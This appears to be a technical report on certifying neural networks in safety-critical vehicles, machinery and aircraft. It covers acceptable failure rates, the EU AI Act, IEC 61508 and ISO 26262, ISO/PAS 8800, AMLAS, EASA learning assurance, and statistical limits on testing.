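R = A / (P(S|C) · P(C|E) · P(E|HB))

Here A is the accepted rate of harm, and R is the accepted rate of the hazardous behaviour HB, in this case false braking. P(E|HB) is the probability that the car is in a situation where false braking could do harm, for example with another car close behind. P(C|E) is the probability that nobody can then prevent the collision, and P(S|C) is the probability that the result is severe enough to count.

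The PRB limit is one collision per 4 million km. Suppose that when the car brakes falsely, another car is close behind in 20% of cases and its driver fails to stop in 10% of those. Every collision counts, so P(S|C) is 1, and 2% of false braking events lead to a counted collision. The car may therefore brake falsely once every 80,000 km. If it brakes only when the radar confirms an obstacle detected by the camera network, and the radar wrongly confirms one in 100 of the network's false detections, the network may make a false detection once every 800 km. Testing that limit takes 5,000 times less driving than testing a limit of one event per 4 million km.

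Each factor is an assumption that someone has to justify. If metal bridges cause errors in both sensors, so that the radar confirms one false obstacle in ten, the network's allowance falls to one false obstacle every 8,000 km. Betschinske and colleagues also repeat several warnings from earlier work by Putze and others. Several kinds of hazardous behaviour can lead to the same harm, in which case their contributions must be added. The probabilities can also depend on the system, since a self-driving car partly determines which situations it gets into. Finally, the formula doesn't show how certain each factor is, so a precise-looking target can rest on rough guesses.

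Kläs and colleagues divide the target further within the network, starting from their limit of 0.002 for stop signs missed without warning. They estimate that the recogniser will be used outside its intended conditions in 0.05% of cases, for example after the car crosses from Germany into France or after the authorities redesign the signs. Nobody can test all such cases, so they assume that the network fails in every one:

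p ≤ p_in · (1 − p_out) + p_out

With p_out at 0.0005, the permitted failure probability inside the intended conditions, p_in, falls to about 0.0015. If 0.1% of the test labels are also wrong, each of them might hide a failure, so the failure probability measured in testing must stay below 0.0005. Together, p_out and the labelling errors take up three quarters of the total allowance. A monitor that catches some failures during operation can restore part of it.

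### Who decides in law?

Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to reduce risks until the remaining risk from each hazard, and the overall remaining risk, "is judged to be acceptable". It sets no numerical limit and does not specify who judges. In practice the provider judges first, and an assessment body or a public authority may disagree. The article also requires providers to test their systems against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that they have defined beforehand.

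The European Union amended the Act in July 2026, keeping the wording of Article 9 but postponing the duty. It now applies from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as certain biometric systems, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Products of a type already on sale before these dates are generally exempt until their design changes significantly. For some regulated products, the European Commission may limit the duties in Article 9 where product law already protects people equally well.

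One reason for the delay was a shortage of standards. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, lists only one published harmonised standard, on quality management. Companies that follow a harmonised standard are presumed compliant. The others were still in development, so none yet explained what remaining risk is acceptable.

Machinery now falls under separate rules. The EU Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, requires manufacturers to assess risks and reduce them, starting with the design. The 2026 amendment removed machinery from the direct reach of Article 9 and instructed the Commission to add corresponding AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. According to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, published by the French occupational risk organisation EUROGIP, manufacturers will in principle not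 need a separate assessment under the AI Act.

Article 9 does not apply directly to cars and aircraft either, because they have their own approval laws. For cars, those laws draw on United Nations regulations such as No. 157, in force since January 2021, which covers systems that keep a car in its lane without the driver's constant attention. It requires these systems to be free of unreasonable risk, defined by comparison with a car driven by a competent and careful person. This is stricter than a positive risk balance against the average driver, whose record includes collisions caused by drunk and distracted people. The manufacturer has to propose a permitted failure rate for the network and defend it to the national authority that approves the vehicle, because the regulation does not set one.

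## Can safety standards for ordinary software be applied to a neural network?

Safety standards prescribe development measures for software rather than a failure rate. These measures remain useful for the hand-written code around a neural network, but those that depend on reading the program reveal little when applied to learned weights.

### How the standards control faults in hand-written code

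The main standards are IEC 61508-3, which covers safety-related software across industries, ISO 26262-6 for cars, and DO-178C for aircraft. They use different terms but require much the same work. Developers must write down the requirements and link each one to the design, the code and the tests that check it. They follow design and coding rules that limit risky constructions, such as functions that call themselves. Other people review their work. Testers measure structural coverage, the share of the program's parts that the tests have run. Developers also have to justify their trust in compilers and other tools, since a faulty tool can introduce errors into correct code.

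These measures become stricter as the level rises. The simplest form of structural coverage requires the tests to run every statement at least once. Branch coverage requires them to take every decision both ways. Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) also requires them to show that each condition within a decision can change the outcome by itself. The table gives the lowest level at which each standard requires or highly recommends each form:

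| Coverage | IEC 61508-3 (2010) | ISO 26262-6 | DO-178C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Every statement | SIL 2 | ASIL A | DAL C |
| Every branch | SIL 3 | ASIL B | DAL B |
| MC/DC | SIL 4 | ASIL D | DAL A |

More critical software also requires more independent verification. DO-178C sets 62 objectives for DAL C software, and someone other than the developer must verify five of them. For DAL A, it sets 71 objectives, 30 of which require independent verification.

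IEC 61508 grades systematic capability from 1 to 4. The draft of its third edition, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), defines this as a measure of confidence that a system meets its safety requirements for avoiding and controlling systematic faults. According to the draft, the probability of systematic failures "cannot in general be quantified". A manufacturer that has met all the standard's requirements may still claim the target failure rate for a safety function.

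The difficulty with neural networks begins with that permission, because the requirements rest on industrial experience and judgement that come overwhelmingly from software people wrote, not from trained networks.

### What tracing and branch coverage find

The program from the first section computes the average speed of the vehicles ahead but doesn't check whether there are any. If the specification requires it to report "no value" on an empty road, a reviewer who looks for the line that fulfils this requirement will not find one, so tracing reveals the missing check before anyone runs a test. Tracing from code to requirements reveals lines that fulfil no requirement, such as a forgotten debugging command.

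Now suppose the programmer adds the check but makes the new branch return zero, which the braking software would treat as stationary traffic. The testers use recordings that always contain other vehicles, and every test passes. A coverage tool shows that the tests ran only one of the two branches. The testers add a recording of an empty road and find the fault. Branch coverage could not have found the original fault, though, because a missing check has no branch to run.

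For each unit in a layer, the code that runs a stop-sign network multiplies the inputs by weights, adds the results and typically replaces a negative total with zero. The same few lines do this for every unit, so processing a single photograph usually exercises both outcomes of every branch. Testers can therefore reach 100% branch coverage of these lines without showing the network a partly covered sign. ISO/IEC TR 5469, in the Bureau of Indian Standards edition, notes that deep networks typically have no branching statements and that adequate coverage of the possible inputs can be difficult to achieve.

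Tracing fails because no single weight represents partly covered signs. Developers can link the requirement to detect these signs to photographs and tests, but they can't inspect the weights and see that training failed to implement it, the way the reviewer found the missing check. They also can't search the weights for behaviour that isn't in the requirements.

ISO/IEC TR 5469 points to a partial solution in standards for safety sensors, which break the detection of a person down into measurable functions. For example, a certain number of pixels must return a value within a specified tolerance. Developers can trace this kind of requirement whatever technology produces the value. The approach suits a network that estimates distance, because developers can measure the correct distance for each pixel. It helps less with a network that classifies whether the pixels show a person.

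### Going through the standards technique by technique

Researchers had looked for such gaps in ISO 26262 before the current edition appeared in December 2018. In *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017) found that about 40% of the techniques in Part 6 for individual software units did not apply to a component that learns from examples, largely because they assume a program written as a sequence of instructions. In 2018 Salay and Czarnecki assessed each software process requirement in Part 6 and proposed new ones where they found gaps.

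Annex A of ISO/IEC TR 5469 does something similar for IEC 61508-3, with a comment on how each technique applies to AI. Its nine most detailed tables contain 64 entries. The comments accept 37 of these without reservation and attach one to the other 27:

| Group of techniques | Entries | Entries with a reservation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Design and coding standards | 9 | 9 |
| Static analysis (examining code without running it) | 11 | 9 |
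| Modular approach | 6 | 5 |
| Dynamic analysis and testing | 10 | 4 |
| Five other groups, including black-box testing and failure analysis | 28 | 0 |

Nearly all the reservations concern the inside of the program, such as how programmers write it, how large its modules are and which parts the tests run. According to a typical comment, the technique is acceptable for software libraries but very difficult to apply to the model. There are no reservations about techniques that treat the program as a black box or analyse the consequences of its failure. The share with reservations, 42%, is not comparable to the similar figure given earlier for ISO 26262, because a reservation is milder than a finding that a technique does not apply.

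The 37 unreserved entries also need careful reading, because the annex covers only elements that can already comply with existing standards, and a technique can count as applicable simply because developers are able to carry it out. For example, another table lists repeating the verification of software modules affected by a change. In ordinary code, an engineer can often show that correcting one module doesn't affect most of the others. Retraining can change every weight in a neural network, so the entire network may be affected. Developers can still carry out the technique, but it no longer saves them from repeating all the tests.

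The annex also proposes new versions of some measures. For example, it suggests limiting a network's units, connections or layers instead of its lines of code, which reveal little about its complexity. It gives no figures for these limits. Some of its judgments are puzzling. It calls stateless design, in which a program keeps no information from one run to the next, "not appropriate" for AI, although a frozen network that classifies one image at a time is stateless.

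### What carries over to the code around the network

A neural network in a car depends on several layers of software. Libraries multiply the matrices, a compiler turns the model into machine code, and other programs prepare the images and schedule the calculation. Developers can apply IEC 61508-3 to much of this software because they can specify the correct result. The product of two matrices is the same whether the network detects stop signs or pedestrians. ISO/IEC TR 5469 similarly separates the model, which depends on the use case, from the elements that do not.

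The code around the network should go through ordinary verification and tool qualification, which exist to catch faults such as the compiler bugs described earlier. According to the summary of the final text of Part 3, IEC (2026) is adding an annex of requirements for software tools used during development and new requirements on regression testing (repeating earlier tests after a change).

Safety standards are harder to apply to training tools. The annex to ISO/IEC TR 5469 acknowledges that certified tools are hard to require because developers typically use off-the-shelf software. It therefore distinguishes training from inference, the running of the finished network. Developers can train with TensorFlow, a general-purpose library, and then convert the model for inference with TensorRT, which the annex describes as certified.

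This division is practical but leaves a gap. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 puts a tool in its most demanding category if the tool's output contributes, directly or indirectly, to the program that runs in the product. Weights are such an output, and silent bugs in training libraries can damage them. A manufacturer that trains with unqualified tools therefore relies on tests of the finished network to reveal any damage.

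### Technology classes and usage levels

ISO/IEC TR 5469 offers a scheme for deciding how far existing standards go in a particular case. It sorts AI technology into three classes:

- *Class I*: Developers can build and review the technology under existing functional safety standards.
- *Class II*: Existing standards are not enough, but developers can identify additional methods that achieve the necessary risk reduction.
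- *Class III*: Nobody knows a suitable set of methods.

One product can contain components of different classes. The library that multiplies matrices may belong to Class I while the network that uses it belongs to Class II or III. A model learned from data can also belong to Class I. Suppose an algorithm learns to shut down a motor when its temperature exceeds a + b × load. Engineers can check a and b against what they know about the motor, and the report allows them to treat a model analysed and verified in this way as Class I.

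The scheme also considers what the AI does. In the following table, the examples are illustrative:

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A1 | Part of a safety-related system, with automated decisions possible | A network triggers a robot's emergency stop |
| A2 | Part of a safety-related system, without automated decisions | A network helps diagnose a worn sensor |
| B1 | Used only in development, where the resulting function can make automated decisions | A tool generates part of a braking program |
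| B2 | Used only in development, without automated decisions | A tool suggests additional tests |
| C | Outside the safety function but able to affect it indirectly | A planner chooses a robot's route |
| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it | A car's isolated music player recommends songs |

At level D, developers can use existing standards for any class, because the task is to keep the AI separate from the safety function. At the other levels, Class I needs only existing standards, Class II needs additional requirements, and Class III has no known solution. The scheme allows the AI to keep learning in service only at level D.

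The report classifies the neural networks in two products. The first product is a robot that carries materials around a warehouse. Its network estimates distances from camera images, and ordinary code uses those distances to build a three-dimensional view and stop the motor if the view shows a safety violation. The second is a car whose network perceives the road from camera images. Both networks belong to usage level A1, because their outputs can lead to an automatic decision in a safety-related system.

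The report puts both networks in Class II. To reach this result, analysts list desirable properties, such as robustness to small changes in the input, and look for methods that support each property at three stages: acquiring data, learning from it and producing outputs. Not every property matters at every stage, so each product has 12 relevant combinations of property and stage. The report works out one combination for each product. For the car, it covers the specification of data and labels, with example criteria such as having two people label every image independently and a third relabel a random 10%. For the robot, it covers verification, including what counts as a correct output and when to stop testing.

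Class II is therefore a weaker result than it may appear. Analysts can assign it once they have found methods for the relevant properties, but labelling 10% of the images a third time does not establish how often the car will miss a pedestrian. The report notes that the additional methods vary in effectiveness between applications and usage levels. It also bases Class III on what people knew at the time of publication, so a network can move from Class III to Class II without any change to its weights.

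Usage levels can also be easy to misjudge. Suppose the warehouse robot also uses a learned route planner, and its designers isolate the planner completely from the software that stops the robot. If the planner often steers the robot close to people, the stop function has to act more often and has more chances to fail. The planner then fits level C, even though its isolation suggests level D, because the report's example of level C is a change in how often a safety system must act.

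### AI in the 2010 edition of IEC 61508

Engineers often cite the 2010 edition as advising against AI at higher safety levels. According to *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, a blog post from the chip maker Analog Devices, AI is "not recommended" above SIL 1, and the standard is neutral at SIL 1.

The entry behind this summary is narrower. Its full title is "Artificial intelligence – fault correction", and it appears in the table of software architecture techniques between graceful degradation and dynamic reconfiguration, which are both ways for a running system to cope with a fault. A network that recognises stop signs does not correct faults, so the entry does not directly cover it. Developers may also still use a technique that is "not recommended" if they explain their reasons and the assessor agrees.

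On this narrower reading, the edition doesn't advise against a stop-sign network, but it still contains no measures designed for one, so a manufacturer cannot reach a SIL simply by following it.

iTeh Standards' *Railway Applications* describes a planned amendment to the railway software standard. The amendment would clarify that the table containing the standard's entry on AI and machine learning is meant mainly for the architecture of safety-related functions and does not strictly apply to support tools.

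### What changes in the third edition

The third edition had not replaced the 2010 edition by mid-November 2026. IEC registered the final text of Part 3 for formal approval on 1 June. Voting on Parts 1 and 3 had closed by 13 November, but both were still in development.

IEC (2026) explains in its summary of the final Part 1 that the scope now uses software technology classes to clarify the position of AI. The summary lists no new requirements for developing AI and refers to external guidance. The final Part 3 has a separate annex on "data driven systems". In the 2025 draft, the headings of this annex concern systems that users adapt by setting parameters, although the name might suggest machine learning.

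IEC's 2025 drafts differ on which classes the standard covers. The Part 1 draft applies the standard to Class I software, and to Class II software in combination with ISO/IEC TS 22440, a technical specification that sets requirements for the subject covered by ISO/IEC TR 5469. It mentions Class III only to explain that safety integrity levels can still apply to the hardware that runs such software. The Part 3 draft lists all three classes as covered. Taken literally, this would include technology for which nobody knows suitable methods.

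The discrepancy is most likely an editing error, since the two drafts also cite different clause numbers for the definitions of the classes. The wording in Part 1 makes more sense. IEC's summaries of the final texts do not list the classes that the standard covers, so they do not resolve the discrepancy.

For Class II, much depends on ISO/IEC TS 22440, which is also unfinished. Its first part, listed as a project in DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, will set requirements for AI inside safety functions, for conventional safety functions that protect against an AI system, and for AI that helps develop or verify safety functions. The vote on a committee draft of the third part, which contains examples, closed on 11 April 2026, according to the catalogue entry for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence*. Until the specification appears, a manufacturer with a Class II network has to choose the additional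 methods itself and persuade an assessor that they are sufficient.

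## What do development processes written for machine learning require?

A car maker that has to choose additional methods for a neural network can start from ISO/PAS 8800, the specification for AI in road vehicles. It adds steps for components that learn from data. Each step targets particular systematic faults and leaves a record that an assessor can inspect:

| Step | Faults it targets | Record it leaves |
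| --- | --- | --- |
| Safety requirements | A vague or incomplete description of what the network must do | Definition of the possible inputs, requirements, known weaknesses |
| Data | Missing, unbalanced or wrongly labelled examples | Data requirements, analysis of the data's weaknesses, results of checks |
| Design | An unsuitable network or training method, or harmful differences between the training computer and the car | Architecture, description of the development process, trained network |
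| Verification and validation | Any departure from the requirements, whatever its cause | Verification and validation reports |
| Safety analysis | Causes of error that the earlier steps missed | Causes found and measures chosen |
| Operation | Assumptions that no longer hold, and new faults from retraining | Field data and the approval of each modified version |

Developers repeat these steps as they learn more about the network. ISO leaves the hazard analysis of the whole car to other standards. ISO cannot give detailed requirements that would make the residual risk acceptably low, so developers use the records to write a safety argument for their particular product.

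### From a safety limit to a metric

Hawkins's use case, published by the British standards body BSI, applies most of this life cycle to a network that detects road signs in the United Kingdom. The example is simplified and goes through the steps once, but its requirements are concrete enough to check.

Developers first define the inputs by specifying the road conditions in which the car must work and the format of the images, such as their size and resolution. They then derive three safety requirements for stop signs. The first, quoted at the start of this report, is that the network detect the sign in 95% of frames within 80 metres. The second limits false detections. Its wording is ambiguous, but it most likely means that the network must report no stop sign in more than 99% of the frames that contain none. At 30 frames a second, a network that barely met this limit would report a false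 sign about every three seconds, so the software that uses its output has to wait until several frames show a sign before braking. The third requirement is that the network place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

These requirements describe the road, but developers train and compare networks using metrics computed from images. Hawkins therefore combines all three in one metric, mean average precision. The network draws a box around each sign it finds, and testers compare this box with one that a person drew. The testers divide the area the two boxes share by the total area the boxes cover, and count the detection as correct if the result is high enough. Recall is the share of real signs that the network finds, and precision is the share of its detections that are real signs. Average precision summarises precision across all levels of recall, and mean average precision is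 the mean of this value over the classes of sign. For stop signs, Hawkins requires at least 0.90.

Hawkins notes that developers must show that this threshold satisfies the three safety requirements. It does not satisfy the first. Suppose a network finds the stop sign in 92% of frames, draws every box perfectly and never reports a sign that isn't there. Its precision is 1 up to a recall of 0.92 and zero beyond that, so its average precision is 0.92. The network passes the test but falls short of the required 95%. A separate requirement on recall would rule out such a network.

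A second requirement on the network extends the 0.90 threshold to difficult conditions: four levels of rain, four levels of fog, four glare conditions, three kinds of ambient light, three degrees of obscuration and three degrees of damage. These conditions include the half-hidden stop sign, because the highest degree of obscuration is 50%.

### Requirements for the data

Hawkins derives five example requirements for the data:

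1. The images must be sufficiently representative of those from the car's own camera.
2. All signs in the images must be signs found on UK roads.
3. Each box must contain the whole sign, including any hidden part.
4. Every type of sign must have the same number of examples.
5. The data must include every viable combination of the listed conditions.

The fifth requirement is hard to meet. The six conditions have 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations, but the data set contains about 52,000 images of 43 classes of sign, or roughly 1,200 per class. Even if every image in a class showed a different combination, some combinations would be missing. Some combinations are not viable, but real images also cluster in ordinary weather. The developers in the use case find too few images with heavy rain, so they create artificial ones. They use simple mathematical models to add fog and generative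 AI to add rain and glare, then inspect a random sample of the results.

The labelling check targets a fault described earlier, in which labellers leave partly covered signs unmarked. Labellers receive training before they start, particularly on partly covered signs, and someone checks a random sample of the boxes.

Other checks are weaker. The images come from Germany, so the developers remove signs that do not apply in the UK. This satisfies the second requirement as written, but the data still lack British signs that have no German counterpart. For the first requirement, the developers record that the two cameras perform comparably and have the same resolution, but not that Germans drive on the right, which puts most signs on the opposite side of the picture from where they would be in the UK. A careful reviewer could notice both gaps because the requirements and their evidence are written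 side by side.

### Choosing a network and verifying it

The developers start from a network that already worked in an autonomous truck and continue training it on the new images. This saves time, but the truck's network may contain faults from its own training data, which the checks on the new images do not cover. A development log records this choice and the reasons for it. ISO/PAS 8800 also has a clause on confidence in AI development frameworks and tools, an area where standards for ordinary software are weak.

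Training produces many candidate networks. The developers test them on the 20% of images they set aside, keep those that meet the requirements, and choose the one with the best balance between missed signs and false detections. They have to decide how seriously each type of error affects the car, because a candidate that misses fewer signs may produce more false detections.

People who took no part in development then assemble a separate set of verification images. They add extreme conditions and combinations known to be difficult, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and low light. DeepCert, a method that combines testing with formal verification, measures how much artificial haze the chosen network can tolerate. The network keeps its mean average precision at 0.9 or above up to a haze level of 0.5.

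This test is meant to show that the network spots stop signs in fog at least as well as a competent human driver. The haze result alone can't show this, because the use case doesn't include how far a driver can see at the same haze level. The result is still useful because ISO/PAS 8800 requires developers to tell the designers of the wider system about any part of the input space where the network fails its requirements. The designers can then restrict the car to lighter fog.

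### Safety analysis and changes after release

Verification can show that a network fails in dense haze without showing why. According to Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2025) in *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles*, analysts usually respond to a failed test by estimating the risk, looking for the root cause, and then changing the requirements, the data, the model or the development process. The haze failure might come from too few foggy photographs or from unrealistic artificial fog, and these need different remedies.

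Safety analysis can also find faults in components that developers had considered harmless. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the chip maker Qualcomm. A car lets its driver take their hands off the wheel, but only on motorways. Its perception software mistakes a similar road beside the motorway for the motorway, so the car offers hands-free driving there. The usual analysis under ISO 26262 assigns this hazard no automotive safety integrity level, partly because the driver remains responsible. However, an analysis of functional insufficiencies under ISO 21448 finds that the car could leave its lane and cause severe injuries. Developers who apply the steps for machine learning only to components with an integrity level would miss this hazard.

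Abbaspour and colleagues turn this finding into nine requirements, offered as a proof of concept. One of them sets two limits that can conflict. The software must correctly judge whether the car is on a permitted road at least 99% of the time, and it must make no more than one false classification in ten hours. Another requirement calls for an updated confidence score at least five times a second, which is 180,000 scores in ten hours. If the software classifies the road each time, 99% accuracy allows 1,800 wrong answers in ten hours, while the other limit allows one. Developers could reconcile the two limits by counting each unbroken run of wrong answers as one false classification, but the requirement would have to specify this.

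The last step covers the car in service. ISO/PAS 8800 calls for developers to collect data from the field and periodically re-evaluate the safety argument, even if the network stays the same, because the camera ages and the traffic changes. According to Abbaspour and colleagues, developers must also obtain a new approval for any modified AI system before releasing it. This matters particularly for retraining, which can disturb behaviour that was sound before.

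### A battery estimator as a test case

Skoglund and colleagues, at the Swedish research institute RISE, examined how an independent assessor could combine ISO/PAS 8800 with ISO 26262. Their example is a network that estimates how much charge remains in an electric car's battery. If the estimate is too low, the car may overcharge the battery, which can then overheat and release gas into the passenger compartment.

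The network makes each estimate from 300 successive readings of voltage, current and temperature. In the proposed design, a simple monitor without AI also receives the voltage and temperature, and blocks any estimate that could lead to overheating. ISO 26262 covers the monitor and ISO/PAS 8800 covers the network, so the strictest requirements can be assigned to the monitor, the simpler component. The network keeps some of the safety requirements unless the monitor can intervene in every type of network failure.

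The researchers used a network that another group had trained. They fixed one bit at a time at 0 or 1 in its 64-bit inputs and compared the new estimates with the originals. Faults in the voltage readings caused the largest errors, followed by current and then temperature. Fixing bits at 0 distorted the temperature data most but changed the estimates least, so the size of an input error was a poor predictor of its effect.

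The inputs lie between 0 and 1, so a range check can catch some faults in their stored bits but not others. If one bit is stuck at 1, a reading of 0.8 becomes 1.6, which the check would reject, but if the bit next to it is stuck at 0, the reading becomes 0.2, which looks valid. A monitor therefore also needs to check whether readings change implausibly fast or contradict each other.

The experiment measured how the network responds to broken sensors and hardware. It didn't measure how many systematic faults remained after development, or test the monitor, which the researchers plan to do later. The training data does point to a possible systematic fault, however. The network learned from six discharge cycles of a battery, but overcharging happens while a battery charges. Skoglund and colleagues believe their results also illustrate what would happen during charging. A data requirement that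 listed charging among the operating conditions would have exposed this gap before any test.

### AMLAS

The order of steps in the road-sign use case comes from an older method. Researchers at the University of York published AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) in 2021, with Hawkins as first author. It applies to any industry and has six stages:

1. *Scoping*: Developers describe the component's role in the wider system and the safety requirements it must meet.
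2. *Safety requirements*: They translate these into requirements on the network's performance and robustness.
3. *Data management*: They specify, collect and check the data.
4. *Model learning*: They train candidate networks, select one and record their reasons.
5. *Model verification*: They check the selected network with data that had no part in its development.
6. *Model deployment*: They test the network inside the wider system and plan how to detect violated assumptions in operation.

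Each stage produces evidence and one part of a written safety argument. The road-sign use case includes the parts for the first five stages and stops before deployment.

### Learning assurance in aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) calls its development process for machine learning "learning assurance". This process is part of a broader set of requirements that EASA (2026) describes as AI assurance. These requirements include evidence that a system performs its intended function safely within its declared operating conditions, and controls on how developers collect, select and label data.

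Engineers often draw ordinary development as a V, with the left side descending from requirements to code and the right side rising through increasingly complete tests. *CoDANN II* (2021), a report by the aviation safety agency EASA and Daedalean, a company that develops neural networks for aircraft, describes a W instead. In the first V, developers specify requirements, manage the data and train the model, then verify the learning process. In the second, they implement the model on the aircraft's computer and verify the implemented version. Independent checks of the data and the learning follow before developers verify the original requirements.

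The second V is meant to catch faults caused by conversion, such as the changed answers of the 8-bit image classifiers described earlier. ISO/PAS 8800 also requires developers to evaluate differences between the development computer and the target computer, but the W includes a second round of verification in its basic plan. To make individual steps more practical, EASA's MLEAP research project tested methods and tools for judging whether a data set is complete and representative. EASA assigns these methods and tools to the data management and independent verification steps of the W.

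None of this is yet binding. EASA published its first proposed rules on 10 November 2025, covering AI that assists people or works cooperatively with them. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported that comments closed in March 2026 and that the agency had still not published its responses in September. A second proposal will adapt the general rules to individual areas of aviation, and *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reported that EASA planned to issue it in 2026. EASA has also drafted an extension of its guidance to cover reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and operations without a person present. It invited comments on that draft until 12 August 2026.

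The detailed industry standard is also unfinished. Two aviation standards bodies, SAE International and EUROCAE, are preparing it jointly as ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. Their slides, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (August 2025), gave June 2026 as the publication target and reported about 1,800 comments from a first ballot. EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, still lists the document as a draft, now due on 31 December 2026. A companion document with worked use cases has slipped from the second quarter of 2026 to June 2027.

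The first edition will cover only networks that learn from labelled examples and do not change once in service. It will also go no higher than development assurance level C, which applies to software whose failure could seriously reduce safety margins. Developers cannot use the standard if the hazard analysis demands level A or B, where a failure could destroy the aircraft or kill people. According to the slides, the reason for this limit is the uncertainties of a new technology.

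According to the same slides, a deployed model is qualified if and only if it is correct, but safety in machine learning means meeting performance thresholds and accepting some error. These statements are compatible only if "correct" means meeting those thresholds, so a qualified network can still contain systematic faults.

### Diligence and failure rates

A developer can complete every step of these processes without learning how often the network will fail on the road. The records document careful work, such as training the labellers and keeping the verification images separate. The verification score does not give the failure rate either, because the testers deliberately added difficult images, which are now more common in the set than in traffic.

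The road-sign use case supports this criticism. Its developers trained many candidate networks under the same process and had to test them to find which met the requirements. If the process determined how well a network performs, they could have picked any of them. Aviation's limit at level C is a sensible response to the same problem because it restricts the damage a fault can do without assuming anyone knows how rare the fault is.

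A development process can, however, prevent faults that tests rarely reveal. Suppose one stop sign in 100,000 has a certain kind of damage and the network misses every sign damaged this way. A test with 1,500 representative signs has about a 1.5% chance of including one. A team that lists damage among its conditions, as Hawkins does, has a reason to photograph damaged signs even if they are rare.

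Some faults, such as the consistent labelling errors and the leakage described earlier, even make the test results look better. More testing on the same images would not help, but clear labelling instructions and independently collected verification data might. A measured failure rate is therefore credible only if the process behind the test data was sound. (The next section explains how to calculate such a rate.)

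A development process covers only the conditions and faults that someone thought to list, and it depends on reviewers noticing mistakes. The road-sign example keeps its 0.90 threshold throughout, although a network can meet that threshold and still miss the 95% requirement.

The size of the benefit is unknown. To measure it, several teams would have to build the same network with and without the process, and someone else would compare the results on data none of the teams had seen. Neither case study does this. Hawkins follows a single project, and Skoglund and colleagues tested a finished network from another group. The processes are also new, since ISO published its specification only in December 2024 and the aviation standard is still a draft. Developers therefore have no basis yet for claiming that a process reduces a network's failure rate by a particular factor.

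## How far can testing bound the failure rate?

Testers estimate how often a finished network fails by running it on inputs like those it will receive in service and counting the failures. The count alone can be misleading, because a small test may produce no failures by chance. Statistical methods convert the count into an upper bound on the failure probability, and the size of the test limits how low that bound can go.

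### The binomial bound

Suppose testers show a frozen network n photographs of stop signs. They choose the photographs independently of one another, and each kind of sign appears as often as it does on the road. If the network misses a sign with probability p, the probability of k misses or fewer is

P(X ≤ k) = Σ C(n, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, with i running from 0 to k

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i photographs out of n. The larger p is, the less likely a result this good becomes. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that probability is 5%.

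If the network misses nothing, only the term for i = 0 remains:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. With 1,500 signs and no misses, the bound is 0.002. Each miss raises it:

| Misses in the test | Upper bound at 95% confidence | Signs needed for a bound of 0.002 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 3.00/n | 1,500 |
| 1 | 4.74/n | 2,400 |
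| 2 | 6.30/n | 3,200 |
| 5 | 10.51/n | 5,300 |

The 95% describes the test procedure. A network that misses 0.2% of signs or more will pass the 1,500-sign test at most one time in 20. A network that has passed is not necessarily 95% likely to be good enough, because that likelihood also depends on what share of the tested networks are bad.

A small test also rejects good networks. If a network misses one sign in 1,000, half the permitted rate, it has only a 22% chance of getting through 1,500 signs without a miss. Developers who expect misses therefore need a larger test that allows some.

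### Why one failure in a billion hours is out of reach

The same reasoning applies to a system that runs continuously, with hours in place of photographs. If the system runs for T hours without a failure, the 95% bound on its failure rate is about 3/T per hour. Supporting a claim that it meets aviation's limit for catastrophic failures, 10⁻⁹ per hour, would therefore take about three billion failure-free hours. That is 342,000 years for one machine, or 342 years for 1,000 machines, running day and night.

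The limit is not too strict. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, cite a calculation that a system meeting it still has about a 10% chance of failing at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. An aircraft has many such systems, so the chance that at least one of them fails is higher.

Also in 1993, Butler and Finelli looked for ways to avoid the long test and found none that worked for flight control (*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*). They considered a program that handles ten inputs a second and must have at most a 10⁻⁹ probability of failing in a ten-hour flight. Its failure probability per input must then be below about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵. A program that just met this requirement would run for an average of 1.1 million years before failing.

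Testing faster than real time can help in some cases. If a system receives K inputs per hour in service and testers need R hours to check each one, the expected time until the first failure appears in testing is

D = R · K · t / P

where P is the permitted probability of failure over t hours. For a system that receives one input a day, with a tenth of a second per test, D falls to 1.3 years. An emergency shutdown function can come close to this because it rarely has to act. Flight control can't, because its inputs arrive ten times a second. Butler and Finelli add that judging whether an answer is correct often takes longer than computing it. This is a serious limit for image recognition, where a computer can process thousands of photographs an hour but people have to collect and label them.

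Developers usually fix each fault that a test reveals, but tests tend to reveal the most active faults early, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them improves reliability less. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from an earlier experiment in which six stages of debugging reduced one program's failure probability per input from 0.98 to 0.0008. If the trend continued, developers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and finding the last of these would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini report the same pattern in a military command and control system. Between its 40th and 130th failures, total testing time grew almost twelvefold while the estimated mean time to failure grew less than fourfold.

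Littlewood and Strigini also consider an observer who has seen a system run for t hours without a failure and knows nothing else about it. For this observer, the probability that the system will survive another t hours is one half. An observer who concludes from 1,000 failure-free hours that a system has an even chance of surviving a million must have believed roughly the same thing before the test began.

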